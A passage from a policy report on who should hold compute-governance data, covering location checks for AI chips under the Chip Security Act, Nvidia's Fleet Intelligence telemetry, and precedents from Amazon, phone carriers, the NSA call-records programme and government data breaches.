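Cost is a smaller obstacle than custody, though estimates vary. IAPS estimates that setting up a network and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) reports that CSET's analysis calls for 39 to 500 landmark servers. A budget of $1 million would allow about $26,000 per server for 39 servers but only $2,000 per server for 500, which would hardly pay for several years of secure hosting. CSET calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial".

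CSET also compared pings with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner in an interview that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. As he described it, the model measured costs and detections, so it probably did not count the harm from a theft of the location data. Pings create a more revealing record than inspections because a ping system adds to its log every day, while an inspector who visits once a year leaves a short report.

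CSET and the June amendment differ on which methods are good enough. CSET assessed five categories of methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inventory tools fell short on security, yet the amendment would accept periodic statements from American companies that all their chips are accounted for, as long as Commerce is satisfied that the companies keep secure control of them. This would create less data to steal, but BIS would be relying on the companies it was checking to report truthfully.

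### Objections and replies

Nvidia has been the most prominent critic. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. Transformer reported that Nvidia also declined to endorse the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, has objected to the bill too.

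The kill-switch objection applied more to the 2025 text, which directed Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (software that stops a chip working outside a set area) or anything else that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. Location checks alone also don't give the government access to a chip's computations, unlike the Clipper design, which gave it access to phone calls.

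A chip would probably sign its replies inside its trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects data even from the computer's own operating system. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that connecting this area to the network would undermine its purpose. It also argues that the landmark servers would be a new target for attackers, who could flood them with traffic until they stopped working or interfere with network delays to produce false locations. It adds that smugglers could keep chips in places where the location estimates are ambiguous.

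Supporters reply that the checks would use existing features, since modern AI chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote machine. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that developers have demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. These points address concerns about new hardware better than concerns about new software. A chip can send a signed reply through its host computer without accepting connections from the internet, but a flaw in the signing software could affect every chip that runs it.

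According to R Street, CSET prefers to put the signing in firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Ordinary software would be cheaper but easier to tamper with. Hardware would be the most secure, but it would not cover chips already in use, and the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes. R Street considers firmware only the least bad of the three options.

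Critics' objections have also shifted away from feasibility. In 2025 Tech Policy Press published the argument that real-time tracking could not work at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. R Street now accepts that a global network is feasible but disputes whether it is worth the security risk. CSET supports the network but thinks its shortcomings have had too little attention. Location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but nobody knows how much smuggling they would deter.

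Commerce could write the rules so that companies keep the data, as the CAIS Action Fund says they would, but neither version of the bill guarantees it. Both would let Commerce demand the location and end user of every covered chip, including chips that nobody suspects have been diverted. Congress could make that description accurate by limiting Commerce's record to chips that had failed a check.

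### The defence bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 5 December Congress had not passed the package, and negotiators could still change the custody terms in Huizenga's amendment. R Street complains that attaching the Act to legislation that Congress passes every year has cut short debate about the Act's risks.

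Scott announced this support shortly before questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require specialist GPU-rental cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Nvidia now accepts some tracking of its chips, so its remaining dispute with Congress is largely over who controls the system and what the law requires of it.

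Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A custodian could meet that aim by storing only a country and a date for each chip. The June amendment would let Commerce keep much more, including each chip's location and current user. If the package becomes law in December and keeps the amendment's timetable, Commerce would have to propose rules by about September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year.

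## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence: telemetry held by the chipmaker

Nvidia already stores compute monitoring data for customers who choose to send it. Its Fleet Intelligence service shows data-centre operators which of their chips are overheating, failing or sitting idle. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported that Nvidia previewed the service in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. This is a clear case of vendor custody, because the telemetry leaves the customer's building and goes to a service that Nvidia runs.

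When Nvidia previewed the service, it described it as opt-in software that customers install themselves, and denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software can read a chip's state but cannot change it. Once Nvidia's planned tracking requirement for GPU clouds outside the United States takes effect, those clouds will have to let Nvidia hold some of their monitoring data in order to do business with it.

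### From a chip in Luleå to Nvidia's portal

In the invented telemetry entry, chip 0041192 drew 690 watts at 02:10:30 on 14 October. If Lindmark Cloud used Fleet Intelligence, that reading would reach Nvidia as follows:

1. Lindmark applies to join, and Nvidia reviews the application. Lindmark then installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine that contains GPUs.
2. The agent reads the chip's power draw through Nvidia's monitoring tools and checks whether the machine is healthy.
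3. Once a minute, the agent sends the past minute's measurements to Nvidia. It also keeps a local copy for 24 hours.
4. Nvidia stores the reading, compares any errors with the machine's history and displays the results in a web portal, where Lindmark can log in to see them.

Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to its *Settings* page. If each Lindmark machine holds eight chips, the 20,000 chips Orrin Labs rents would send 3.6 million reports a day, or 324 million over Orrin's 90-day run.

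The agent's code is open source, so Lindmark can check what leaves its machines, but it cannot check in the same way what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

A regulator would worry instead that the agent runs on a computer the customer controls. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could alter the agent and send false readings. This hardly matters for a maintenance service, because the customer would be misleading only itself.

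### How Nvidia checks that a chip is genuine

The integrity check is harder to fake, because the chip signs the evidence itself. It tests whether the GPU is authentic and whether anyone has tampered with its firmware. Chip 0041192 could not take the test, since it is an H200 from the Hopper generation and the launch post by Nvidia limits the check to the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For one of those, the check has four steps:

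1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
4. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the customer sees the result in the portal.

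The check runs daily by default. Nvidia made the chip, certified its key, supplied the expected values and decides the result, so it is the natural body to authenticate its own hardware. It also means a regulator relying on the result would be relying on Nvidia. A pass doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

Customers can also download an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, according to the company's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*. Lindmark could give this report to a Swedish regulator, which would then know that nobody had edited it and would not need its own copy of the telemetry. But the regulator could not tell from the signature whether Lindmark had left some machines out.

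### What Nvidia receives, and what customers can withhold

| Data | Examples | Default timing | Can the customer turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | GPU serial numbers, machine names, network addresses, software versions | Every hour | Yes |
| Measurements | Power, temperature, memory use, utilisation, traffic between chips | Every minute | Yes, entirely or by category |
| Events and health checks | Driver faults, memory errors, failing links | Every minute | Yes |
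| Integrity evidence | Signed firmware measurements | Every 24 hours | Yes |

Nvidia's *Configuration* guide documents the switches and an offline mode that writes the telemetry to the customer's own files. The agent does not collect code, training data or model weights.

The measurements are still revealing. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists separate figures for different kinds of arithmetic on the tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most AI calculations. High integer activity, for example, points to inference with a compressed model. Kimpson could tell training from inference using electric current alone, and Nvidia would have dozens of measurements. It would also have the serial number and public network address needed to tie the activity to a customer.

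Before the launch, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the service would estimate a chip's location by timing the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, also published before the launch, compared its accuracy to looking up a network address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong town. The release notes confirm that the service has location fields for machines, but don't explain how it fills them. Unlike the mandatory checks in the Chip Security Act, this estimate covers only chips whose owners have enrolled them, and a smuggler would have no reason to enroll any.

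If a smuggled chip did turn up in the portal, Nvidia could not switch it off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggests that the company could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

### Nvidia's terms

Nvidia's general cloud agreement probably applies to Fleet Intelligence, because it covers Nvidia's cloud services and the software that customers install to use them, although a service can have its own terms that take precedence. The agreement allows Nvidia to collect metrics, logs and settings "to operate and improve the Cloud Service" (Nvidia, 2025). This wording limits the purposes of collection and doesn't mention pricing chips or choosing investments. However, "improve" is vague, and Nvidia would be the first to interpret it.

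Telemetry probably also counts as confidential information, which the agreement defines to include anything a reasonable business would recognise as confidential. Nvidia may share such information only with staff, affiliates and contractors who need it for their work under the agreement. This limit should exclude chip salespeople. Nvidia's duty of confidentiality expires five years after disclosure.

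Nvidia may give confidential information to a court or government body with a valid order. It must limit the disclosure to what is necessary and warn the customer first, unless something prevents the warning. This isn't limited to American orders. Nvidia may also report misuse of a service to law enforcement or regulators on its own initiative.

Customers have little power to check any of this. They need Nvidia's written approval to test the security of its cloud services, and further approval to disclose the results. Orrin Labs would be in an even weaker position, because if Lindmark installed the agent, Nvidia would receive measurements of Orrin's run even though Orrin had never signed up for the service.

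### The case for vendors as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks keep records to help governments detect money laundering. One of the four jobs it proposes for providers is record keeping, which means selectively collecting high-level information about how customers use computing power. It treats reporting to the government as a separate step, so a provider could keep detailed records for years and send a regulator only the few that the law required.

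Heim and colleagues' main practical argument is that cloud providers already collect most of the data for billing, marketing, optimisation and legal compliance. They argue that providers could probably use it to tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute the job had used, without looking at code or datasets. Providers would need access to the code or datasets to verify finer details, such as what kind of data a model was trained on.

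This arrangement avoids creating another copy of the data that could be stolen, and it is quick to set up. An agency building its own telemetry system would need software on millions of chips, and Nvidia has already written and released such software.

The argument fits cloud providers better than it fits Nvidia. Lindmark cannot bill Orrin without knowing how many chip-hours it used. Nvidia can sell a chip without learning how heavily the buyer uses it, and receives usage data only because customers send it. Fleet Intelligence also gathers data from many competing clouds. If governments made it compulsory, the dominant chipmaker would hold a central store after all, with the breach risk of any central store.

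### How Nvidia could misuse the data

Several parts of Nvidia's business could profit from its customers' telemetry. It sells chips, decides who gets scarce ones first, invests in companies that buy them and rents out computing power through its DGX Cloud. Some customers deal with it in more than one of these roles. For example, Nvidia is an investor in Lambda, a cloud company that tested Fleet Intelligence before its release.

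| Nvidia's business | What the telemetry could show | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Lindmark's chips are 97% busy | Charging more, because Lindmark cannot afford to wait |
| Allocating supply | A customer's use of Nvidia chips is falling as it tries a rival's | Moving that customer down the queue |
| Investing | A cloud company's chips have been idle for two months | Selling its shares before other investors find out |
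| Renting out GPUs | A competing cloud keeps having failures | Approaching that cloud's customers |

Failure data could matter as much as utilisation. If 200 of Lindmark's 20,000 chips failed in a year, Lindmark wouldn't know whether that 1% failure rate was normal, but Nvidia could compare it with the rate in every other enrolled fleet. If the cause were a design fault, Nvidia would know before its customers did, and would have a financial reason to delay telling them.

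Nobody has shown that Nvidia has done any of these things. It has announced a more ordinary plan to gather anonymous fault data from across its installed base and use it to build models that predict failures. Customers would benefit, because no single operator sees enough rare faults to learn from them. But the anonymity may be weak. Few companies run 20,000 chips of one type, so the size and timing of a group of faults could identify the owner.

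Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators were already investigating competition among large cloud and AI companies. They expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, since the rules would apply only to the largest providers and workloads. This narrow scope limits how many companies are affected, but the customers running those workloads are the ones whose plans a vendor would most like to know.

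### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon has faced the same temptation for years. It holds the sales records of independent merchants who sell through its website and compete with its own retail business. An internal policy barred employees from using individual sellers' data to develop Amazon's own products. In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had done it anyway. That July Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told Congress that he could not guarantee nobody had broken the policy.

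Politico reported in 2021 that Amazon's internal auditors had warned senior managers in 2015 that about 4,700 employees working on the company's own sales had unauthorised access to sellers' data. The auditors could not make managers fix the problem.

The European Commission provisionally concluded in November 2020 that Amazon's retail business was relying on sellers' non-public data. In December 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Amazon, without finding that the company had broken the law. Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated systems would use this data in the retail business that competes with those sellers. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach without first proving that it abused its market position.

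These commitments are much stronger than the old policy because Amazon no longer polices itself. No breach has become public, but outsiders can't judge how well the commitments work because the trustee reports to the Commission. The data commitment lasts only five years, until about December 2027.

### Phone companies and their customers' locations

The American phone companies AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint went further and sold middlemen access to their customers' locations, which the middlemen resold to firms such as roadside assistance services. Contracts limited how the buyers could use the data and required them to get each customer's consent.

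The contracts did not prevent misuse. In 2018 The New York Times reported that Securus, a prison phone company, had let a Missouri sheriff track people without court orders. The sheriff had uploaded irrelevant documents, including an insurance policy, in place of legal authorisation. Verizon had hired an outside auditor to review how buyers used the data, but the auditor did not detect what Securus was doing. In 2019 a journalist at Motherboard paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone.

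In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the carriers almost $200 million, finding that they had left it to buyers to obtain consent and had kept selling location data after learning that their safeguards did not work. Verizon's fine of about $47 million equaled roughly three hours of its revenue. In 2025 one federal appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because the FCC had imposed it without a jury trial, while two others upheld the fines against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review the conflicting rulings. The constitutional dispute is about how the FCC may punish carriers, not whether they protected their customers' location data.

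The carriers stopped the abuse by ending the sales, mostly by 2019. Limits on how data could be used had failed at both Amazon and the carriers, where the company holding the data was also responsible for enforcing them. Audits did little better. Amazon's found a problem, but it persisted, and Verizon's missed one.

Nvidia's terms, like Amazon's old policy, restrict how the company may use the data but don't require an outsider to check. A government that wanted to rely on Fleet Intelligence could ask for terms closer to the 2022 commitments. Under those terms, Nvidia's sales, investment and DGX Cloud staff would have no access to named customers' telemetry, the company would log every search, and an independent trustee would inspect the logs. Customers can also reduce the risk by withholding the most detailed measurements and shortening the retention period, but a regulator investigating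 a training run months later would then find less evidence.

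## US phone records: from a government database to the carriers

The American phone carriers that sold customers' locations also keep records of customers' calls. For years the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, kept its own copy of many of those records. In 2015 Congress ended this and made the NSA ask the carriers for the records it needed. This is the closest case to an experiment in moving the same data from government to private custody, although the president and Congress also changed other rules during the transition.

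### The NSA's copy

The NSA began collecting call records in bulk in late 2001, on presidential orders. From May 2006 it relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications in secret, renewed its approval about every 90 days. Each day, certain carriers sent the NSA nearly all their call records. The records listed the two phone numbers, the date and time, and the length of each call, but not what anyone said.

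The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, described how the database worked in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a phone number, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with terrorism. The search returned the number's contacts (the first hop), their contacts (the second hop) and the contacts of those contacts (the third).

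If every number has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the third hop of a search alone reaches about 422,000 numbers. The NSA used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but on the same assumptions their results would have covered more than 120 million numbers. The agency could copy search results into a second store, which analysts could search without repeating the suspicion test. The test therefore restricted access to the main database much more than it restricted access to the records.

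The NSA also had trouble following its own rules. In early 2009 it told the court that an automated system had been comparing each day's new records with a watch list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had passed the suspicion test. For about six months, the NSA had to get the court's permission for searches. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board blamed such failures on the programme's complexity and size, and found no significant intentional misuse. But because the NSA held the records of almost all those carriers' customers, badly configured software could search them all.

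### Choosing a new custodian

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press in June 2013, and President Obama appointed a five-member Review Group that August. The group's report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), recommended that the carriers or a private third party store the records instead of the government, which would query them when national security required it. In an interview with Cass Sunstein, a member of the group, the journalist Jeffrey Rosen summarised the plan as private storage with access only by court order.

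The group objected to the storage itself, which it thought put privacy and public trust at risk. It also proposed a general rule that the government should not stockpile personal information about Americans for future intelligence searches without a senior policy review.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went further in January 2014 and recommended ending the programme. It found that section 215 did not authorise the collection, partly because the records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and partly because the law allowed only the FBI to obtain records. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme mostly duplicated what the FBI found by other means. The board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress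 that its members agreed unanimously on ten of their twelve recommendations (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014), but two of the five dissented from ending the programme.

The board also opposed giving the records to a new third party. It warned that this would raise difficult questions about liability, accountability, oversight, data security and the temptation to find new uses for the data. Obama made a similar objection in a speech that month, saying that a company set up to store every American's call records for the NSA would be doing the government's job, probably at greater expense and with less accountability. Such a company would also need a full copy of records that the carriers already had, which would give thieves another target.

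The government's main argument against relying on the carriers was that they might delete the records too soon. A government white paper, quoted in emptywheel's blog post *The White Paper's Selective Forgetting on FCC Phone Record Retention History* (2013), said that carriers were not typically required to keep records for the five years the NSA wanted. Federal rules required them to keep some billing records, but only for 18 months. Congress could have ordered the carriers to keep records longer, but the carriers didn't want that duty, and the board had advised against it.

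In March 2014 Obama proposed leaving the records with the carriers for as long as they normally kept them. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection. The section lapsed on 1 June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day, and the bulk collection stopped that November. Leaving the records with the carriers avoided setting up a new institution, and the carriers already had the files and long experience of answering legal demands. But the NSA was no longer guaranteed a five-year history.

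### How a query worked under the new law

The privacy office of the NSA published a description of the new procedure. For a suspect's phone, A, it had five steps:

1. The FBI, through the Justice Department, asks the surveillance court to approve A as a "specific selection term". It must show reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation, and a reasonable suspicion linking A to international terrorism.
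2. If a judge agrees, the court orders carriers to supply records for up to 180 days, which it can renew. In an emergency the Attorney General can approve the search first and apply to the court afterwards.
3. The NSA sends A's number to the carriers. They search their files and return A's calls, which show contact with phones B and C. This is the first hop.
4. The NSA sends B and C back to the carriers, which return those phones' calls with D, E, F and G. This is the second hop, and the NSA may not ask for a third.
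5. The NSA stores the records it receives, and its analysts can search them.

Because of the last step, the government still had a database. It contained only answers to approved queries, but it grew with each one.

### Why a few dozen targets produced so many records

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published yearly totals in its *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*, the source of the figures below.

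| Year | Court orders | Estimated targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534,396,285 |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434,238,543 |

That is about 13.4 million records per target in 2017. The 2018 average would be close to 40 million, but it is less meaningful because some of the records came from orders the court approved in 2017.

The second hop accounts for most of this. ODNI gives an example with one target and seven phones joined by six links. If each linked pair exchanges 500 calls and the carriers supply a record for each side of every call, the NSA receives 6,000 records. If the target instead had 100 contacts and each of them had 100 others, there would be 10,100 links, and the NSA would receive 10.1 million records at the same rate. Forty such targets would produce about 400 million.

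Few people call all their contacts 500 times, so other causes must have contributed. The NSA counted every record it received, including repeats of the same record and records of the same call from two carriers. The totals also included calls with businesses, such as marketing calls. If a target had spoken to a busy call centre, the second hop could include thousands of people with no other connection to the target. According to SC Magazine, ODNI attributed the jump in 2017 partly to changes in how much data the carriers kept. With private custody, carriers' storage decisions could therefore change how much the government collected.

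A count of phone numbers gives a better idea of how many people the programme affected, but the NSA could not produce one until May 2018. From then until the end of the year, it received records involving 19,372,544 different numbers, according to the watchdog group POGO. POGO compares this with the more than 100 million people whose records the old programme could collect under one order. That is a large reduction, but 19 million numbers is still a lot for a programme with 11 targets.

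### Bad records, deletion and the end

In early 2018 NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the records that carriers were sending, including some records that the NSA had no authority to receive. Officials explained that carriers had returned some wrong numbers at the first hop. The NSA then sent these numbers back to the carriers for the second hop and received the call records of people with no connection to a target.

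The agency could not separate the good records from the bad, so on 23 May 2018 it began deleting every call record it had received under the Act since 2015. It announced the deletion the following month (NSA, 2018). Lawfare, a site on national security law, called this "a startling failure" in carrying out the Act. Two senators asked for an independent check, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the deletion had generally worked.

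After deleting its copy of the records, the NSA sent its approved numbers to the carriers again and resumed collecting, which was possible because the carriers still had the originals. But in October 2018 a carrier again supplied records that the court had not authorised, and the NSA shut the programme down in early 2019. The legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

The oversight board published a review of the programme in February 2020. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information that the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to vet someone and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation. The board found no evidence of deliberate abuse.

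Private custody probably wasn't the main reason for this poor yield, since the board had found the old database nearly useless too. The errors had more to do with the new arrangement. The NSA had also received the carriers' data under the old system, but now it used the numbers one company returned, including any wrong ones, to query every other company.

### What moving the records changed

The president and Congress changed the rules in stages. In January 2014 Obama limited searches to two hops from a starting number and announced that a court would approve each starting number except in emergencies. The NSA continued to store all the phone records for almost two more years.

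| Period | Who held the full records | Who normally approved a search | Hops | History available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to early 2014 | Carriers and NSA | NSA officials | 3 | 5 years |
| Early 2014 to November 2015 | Carriers and NSA | The surveillance court | 2 | 5 years |
| November 2015 to early 2019 | Carriers | The surveillance court | 2 | Whatever the carriers kept |

The stricter approval and the lower hop limit therefore did not depend on moving the data, since a government custodian can follow the same rules. After the move in 2015, the NSA no longer had most people's records, so it could not search them by mistake, and a later president could not relax the rules and search a ready-made archive. Someone outside the NSA also saw each court order before handing over any records. This check is useful if the outsider reads the documents, but Securus did not do so when the Missouri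 sheriff uploaded an insurance policy.

The carriers already kept their own records, so the law removed one copy without creating another. This left one fewer place to steal the data from, but it didn't make the carriers' copies safer. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022, from an outside cloud service. Chinese hackers also broke into the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

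Private custody doesn't guarantee that records are deleted quickly either. In 2013 The New York Times reported on Hemisphere, a programme in which the government paid AT&T to let drug investigators search call records going back to 1987. Investigators could get the records with a subpoena that no judge had approved. AT&T's archive went back much further than the NSA's, and investigators needed less permission to use it.

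### The European ruling on private retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different kind of private custody in *Digital Rights Ireland*, decided in April 2014. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications and locations for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could use them against serious crime. The court struck the directive down even though the companies stored the data themselves. It held that requiring them to retain the data seriously interfered with privacy, and that any later government access was a further interference.

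The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also criticised the security rules, which let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data and did not require them to keep it inside the EU, where an independent authority could supervise them.

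Congress avoided part of this problem by not requiring carriers to keep records longer than they already did. Mandatory compute records could be closer to the European case, in which the court objected to compulsory retention. The 2024 US cloud proposal would have required providers to keep identity files for two years after an account closed, whether or not anyone suspected the customer. Leaving those files with the providers would not have answered the court's objection.

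The ruling applies less directly to compute records, because many of them describe companies and machines, and EU law protects personal data more strongly than business data. But identity files also name directors and beneficial owners. In 2022 the same court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, so a European chip registry would probably need to restrict access to those names.

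### Where chips differ from calls

The American experience supports leaving records with a company that already needs them, as Lindmark Cloud needs its billing logs. It is less helpful for records that no company needs, such as who owns a chip after three resales, because a government that wants those records has to make someone collect them.

Limiting the number of hops would also work badly for a chip registry. The phone records covered tens of millions of people, but the hypothetical registry has only 400 owners. If each owner has traded with 20 others, two hops from one suspicious reseller could reach all 400. A court could instead limit investigators to tracing named serial numbers from sale to sale. A chip has only one owner at a time, so each sale would add only one entry to the trail.

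Phone carriers usually have no reason to lie about who called whom, and when a call passes between two carriers, each can have a record of it. A reseller that smuggles chips, however, has a strong reason to falsify its answers, so the agency would need to compare them with the other party's record of each sale. It would also need to label every entry with the company and request it came from. If one company's answers turned out to be wrong, the agency could then delete only those, whereas the NSA had to delete everything it had collected.

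The amount of data also matters less for compute than for calls. People feared the NSA's database largely because years of call records would together reveal someone's private life. But a single notice of a training run can reveal Orrin's plans for the next three months. A court order for that notice alone would be extremely narrow by the phone programme's standards, but it would still put Orrin's most valuable secret in a government file.

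## Breaches of central stores: personnel files, chemical sites, cloud email and wiretap systems

Hackers have stolen sensitive records from both governments and companies. The four American breaches described first hit databases that two federal agencies ran themselves, officials' email stored by Microsoft, and phone carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. US officials or security researchers have linked three of the breaches to China. The cybersecurity agency CISA has not publicly named the hackers who broke into its system.

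### Background files at the personnel office

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, kept records of background investigations for security clearances. Applicants answer more than 100 pages of questions about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. In 2015 OPM discovered that hackers had copied records on about 21.5 million people, including applicants' relatives and friends. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

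OPM was slow to notice intruders. Hackers first entered its systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week, and OPM learned of an intruder in March 2014. It watched that intruder for about two months before shutting it out. By then, other hackers had logged in with a contractor's stolen password. They copied the background files in the summer of 2014, and OPM did not discover this second group until April 2015, 11 months after they arrived.

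In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the Republican majority's staff blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring years of warnings from the agency's inspector general. Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack* quotes the staff as calling the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". Low spending probably contributed too, as OPM spent only a small fraction of what other federal agencies spent on cybersecurity, according to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016). The committee's Democrats rejected parts of the report (Robinson, *The final word on the OPM breach?*, 2016). They put more of the blame on weak security rules for contractors.

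OPM had not encrypted the files. A Homeland Security official told Congress that encryption would not have helped, because the hackers had working logins and the system would have decrypted the files for them.

The theft also exposed people whose files OPM did not have. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The CIA ran its own background checks on its staff, so a Chinese analyst could have looked for its officers by checking which diplomats on the embassy's staff list were missing from the stolen files.

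### The chemical-site registry at CISA

CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool most resembled a compute registry of the four stores. Private companies used it to report to the government which dangerous chemicals they kept, where, and how they guarded them.

Hackers broke in on 23 January 2024 through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device. CISA detected them by 26 January, far faster than OPM had detected its intruders. Four days before the break-in, CISA, which tells other federal agencies how to secure their systems, had ordered them to apply a temporary fix for flaws in the same product because Ivanti had no patch ready.

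In letters to the companies, CISA (2024) warned that the hackers might have seen surveys of chemical holdings, vulnerability assessments, site security plans and details of workers the companies had submitted for vetting. It found no evidence that they had removed any data. CISA said that it had encrypted the data and that the hackers did not have access to the keys. If so, they could probably read little of it.

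The letters are dated 20 June, nearly five months after the break-in. Journalists had already reported the break-in in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. A plant manager who knew in January that outsiders might have the site's security plan could have changed the locks and guard rotas.

No outside body published an inquiry like the one on OPM. CISA's own investigation traced the break-in to the Ivanti flaw, but that doesn't explain why CISA still had the data. The law behind the chemical programme had expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*, so CISA was storing security plans for a programme it could no longer enforce. It may have expected Congress to renew the law. BIS could be in the same position with the answers to its 2024 AI survey, if it still has them.

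### Officials' email at Microsoft

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of American officials who dealt with China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and industry experts. The attack relied on tokens, which are digital passes that tell a mail server that a user has already logged in:

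1. The group obtained a secret key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft has considered 46 theories of how this happened and has not confirmed any of them.
2. The group used the key to sign forged tokens in other people's names.
3. A flaw in Microsoft's software let these consumer tokens open government and business mailboxes as well.
4. The mail servers treated the hackers as the mailboxes' owners and showed them the messages.

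With both the key and the flaw, the group could have opened almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online. It broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included the US ambassador to China and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS.

The State Department noticed first, on 15 June, at least a month after the break-in. Its security staff had written an alert that used a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft on 23 June. A custodian's customers may therefore depend on whichever of them pays for the best monitoring to detect a breach.

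The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it was replacing such keys by hand and stopped after that work contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. Other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. In September 2023, Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of the theft. It realised the mistake soon afterwards but took six months to correct it.

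About five months after the board published its findings, BIS proposed its emailed quarterly notices. AI companies would have sent them to a department whose head had recently had her email read by hackers. In 2006 The Washington Post reported that attacks on BIS itself, through Chinese servers, had forced it to replace hundreds of computers and restrict its staff's internet use for more than a month. Officials said they had no evidence of lost data.

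### Wiretap systems at the phone carriers

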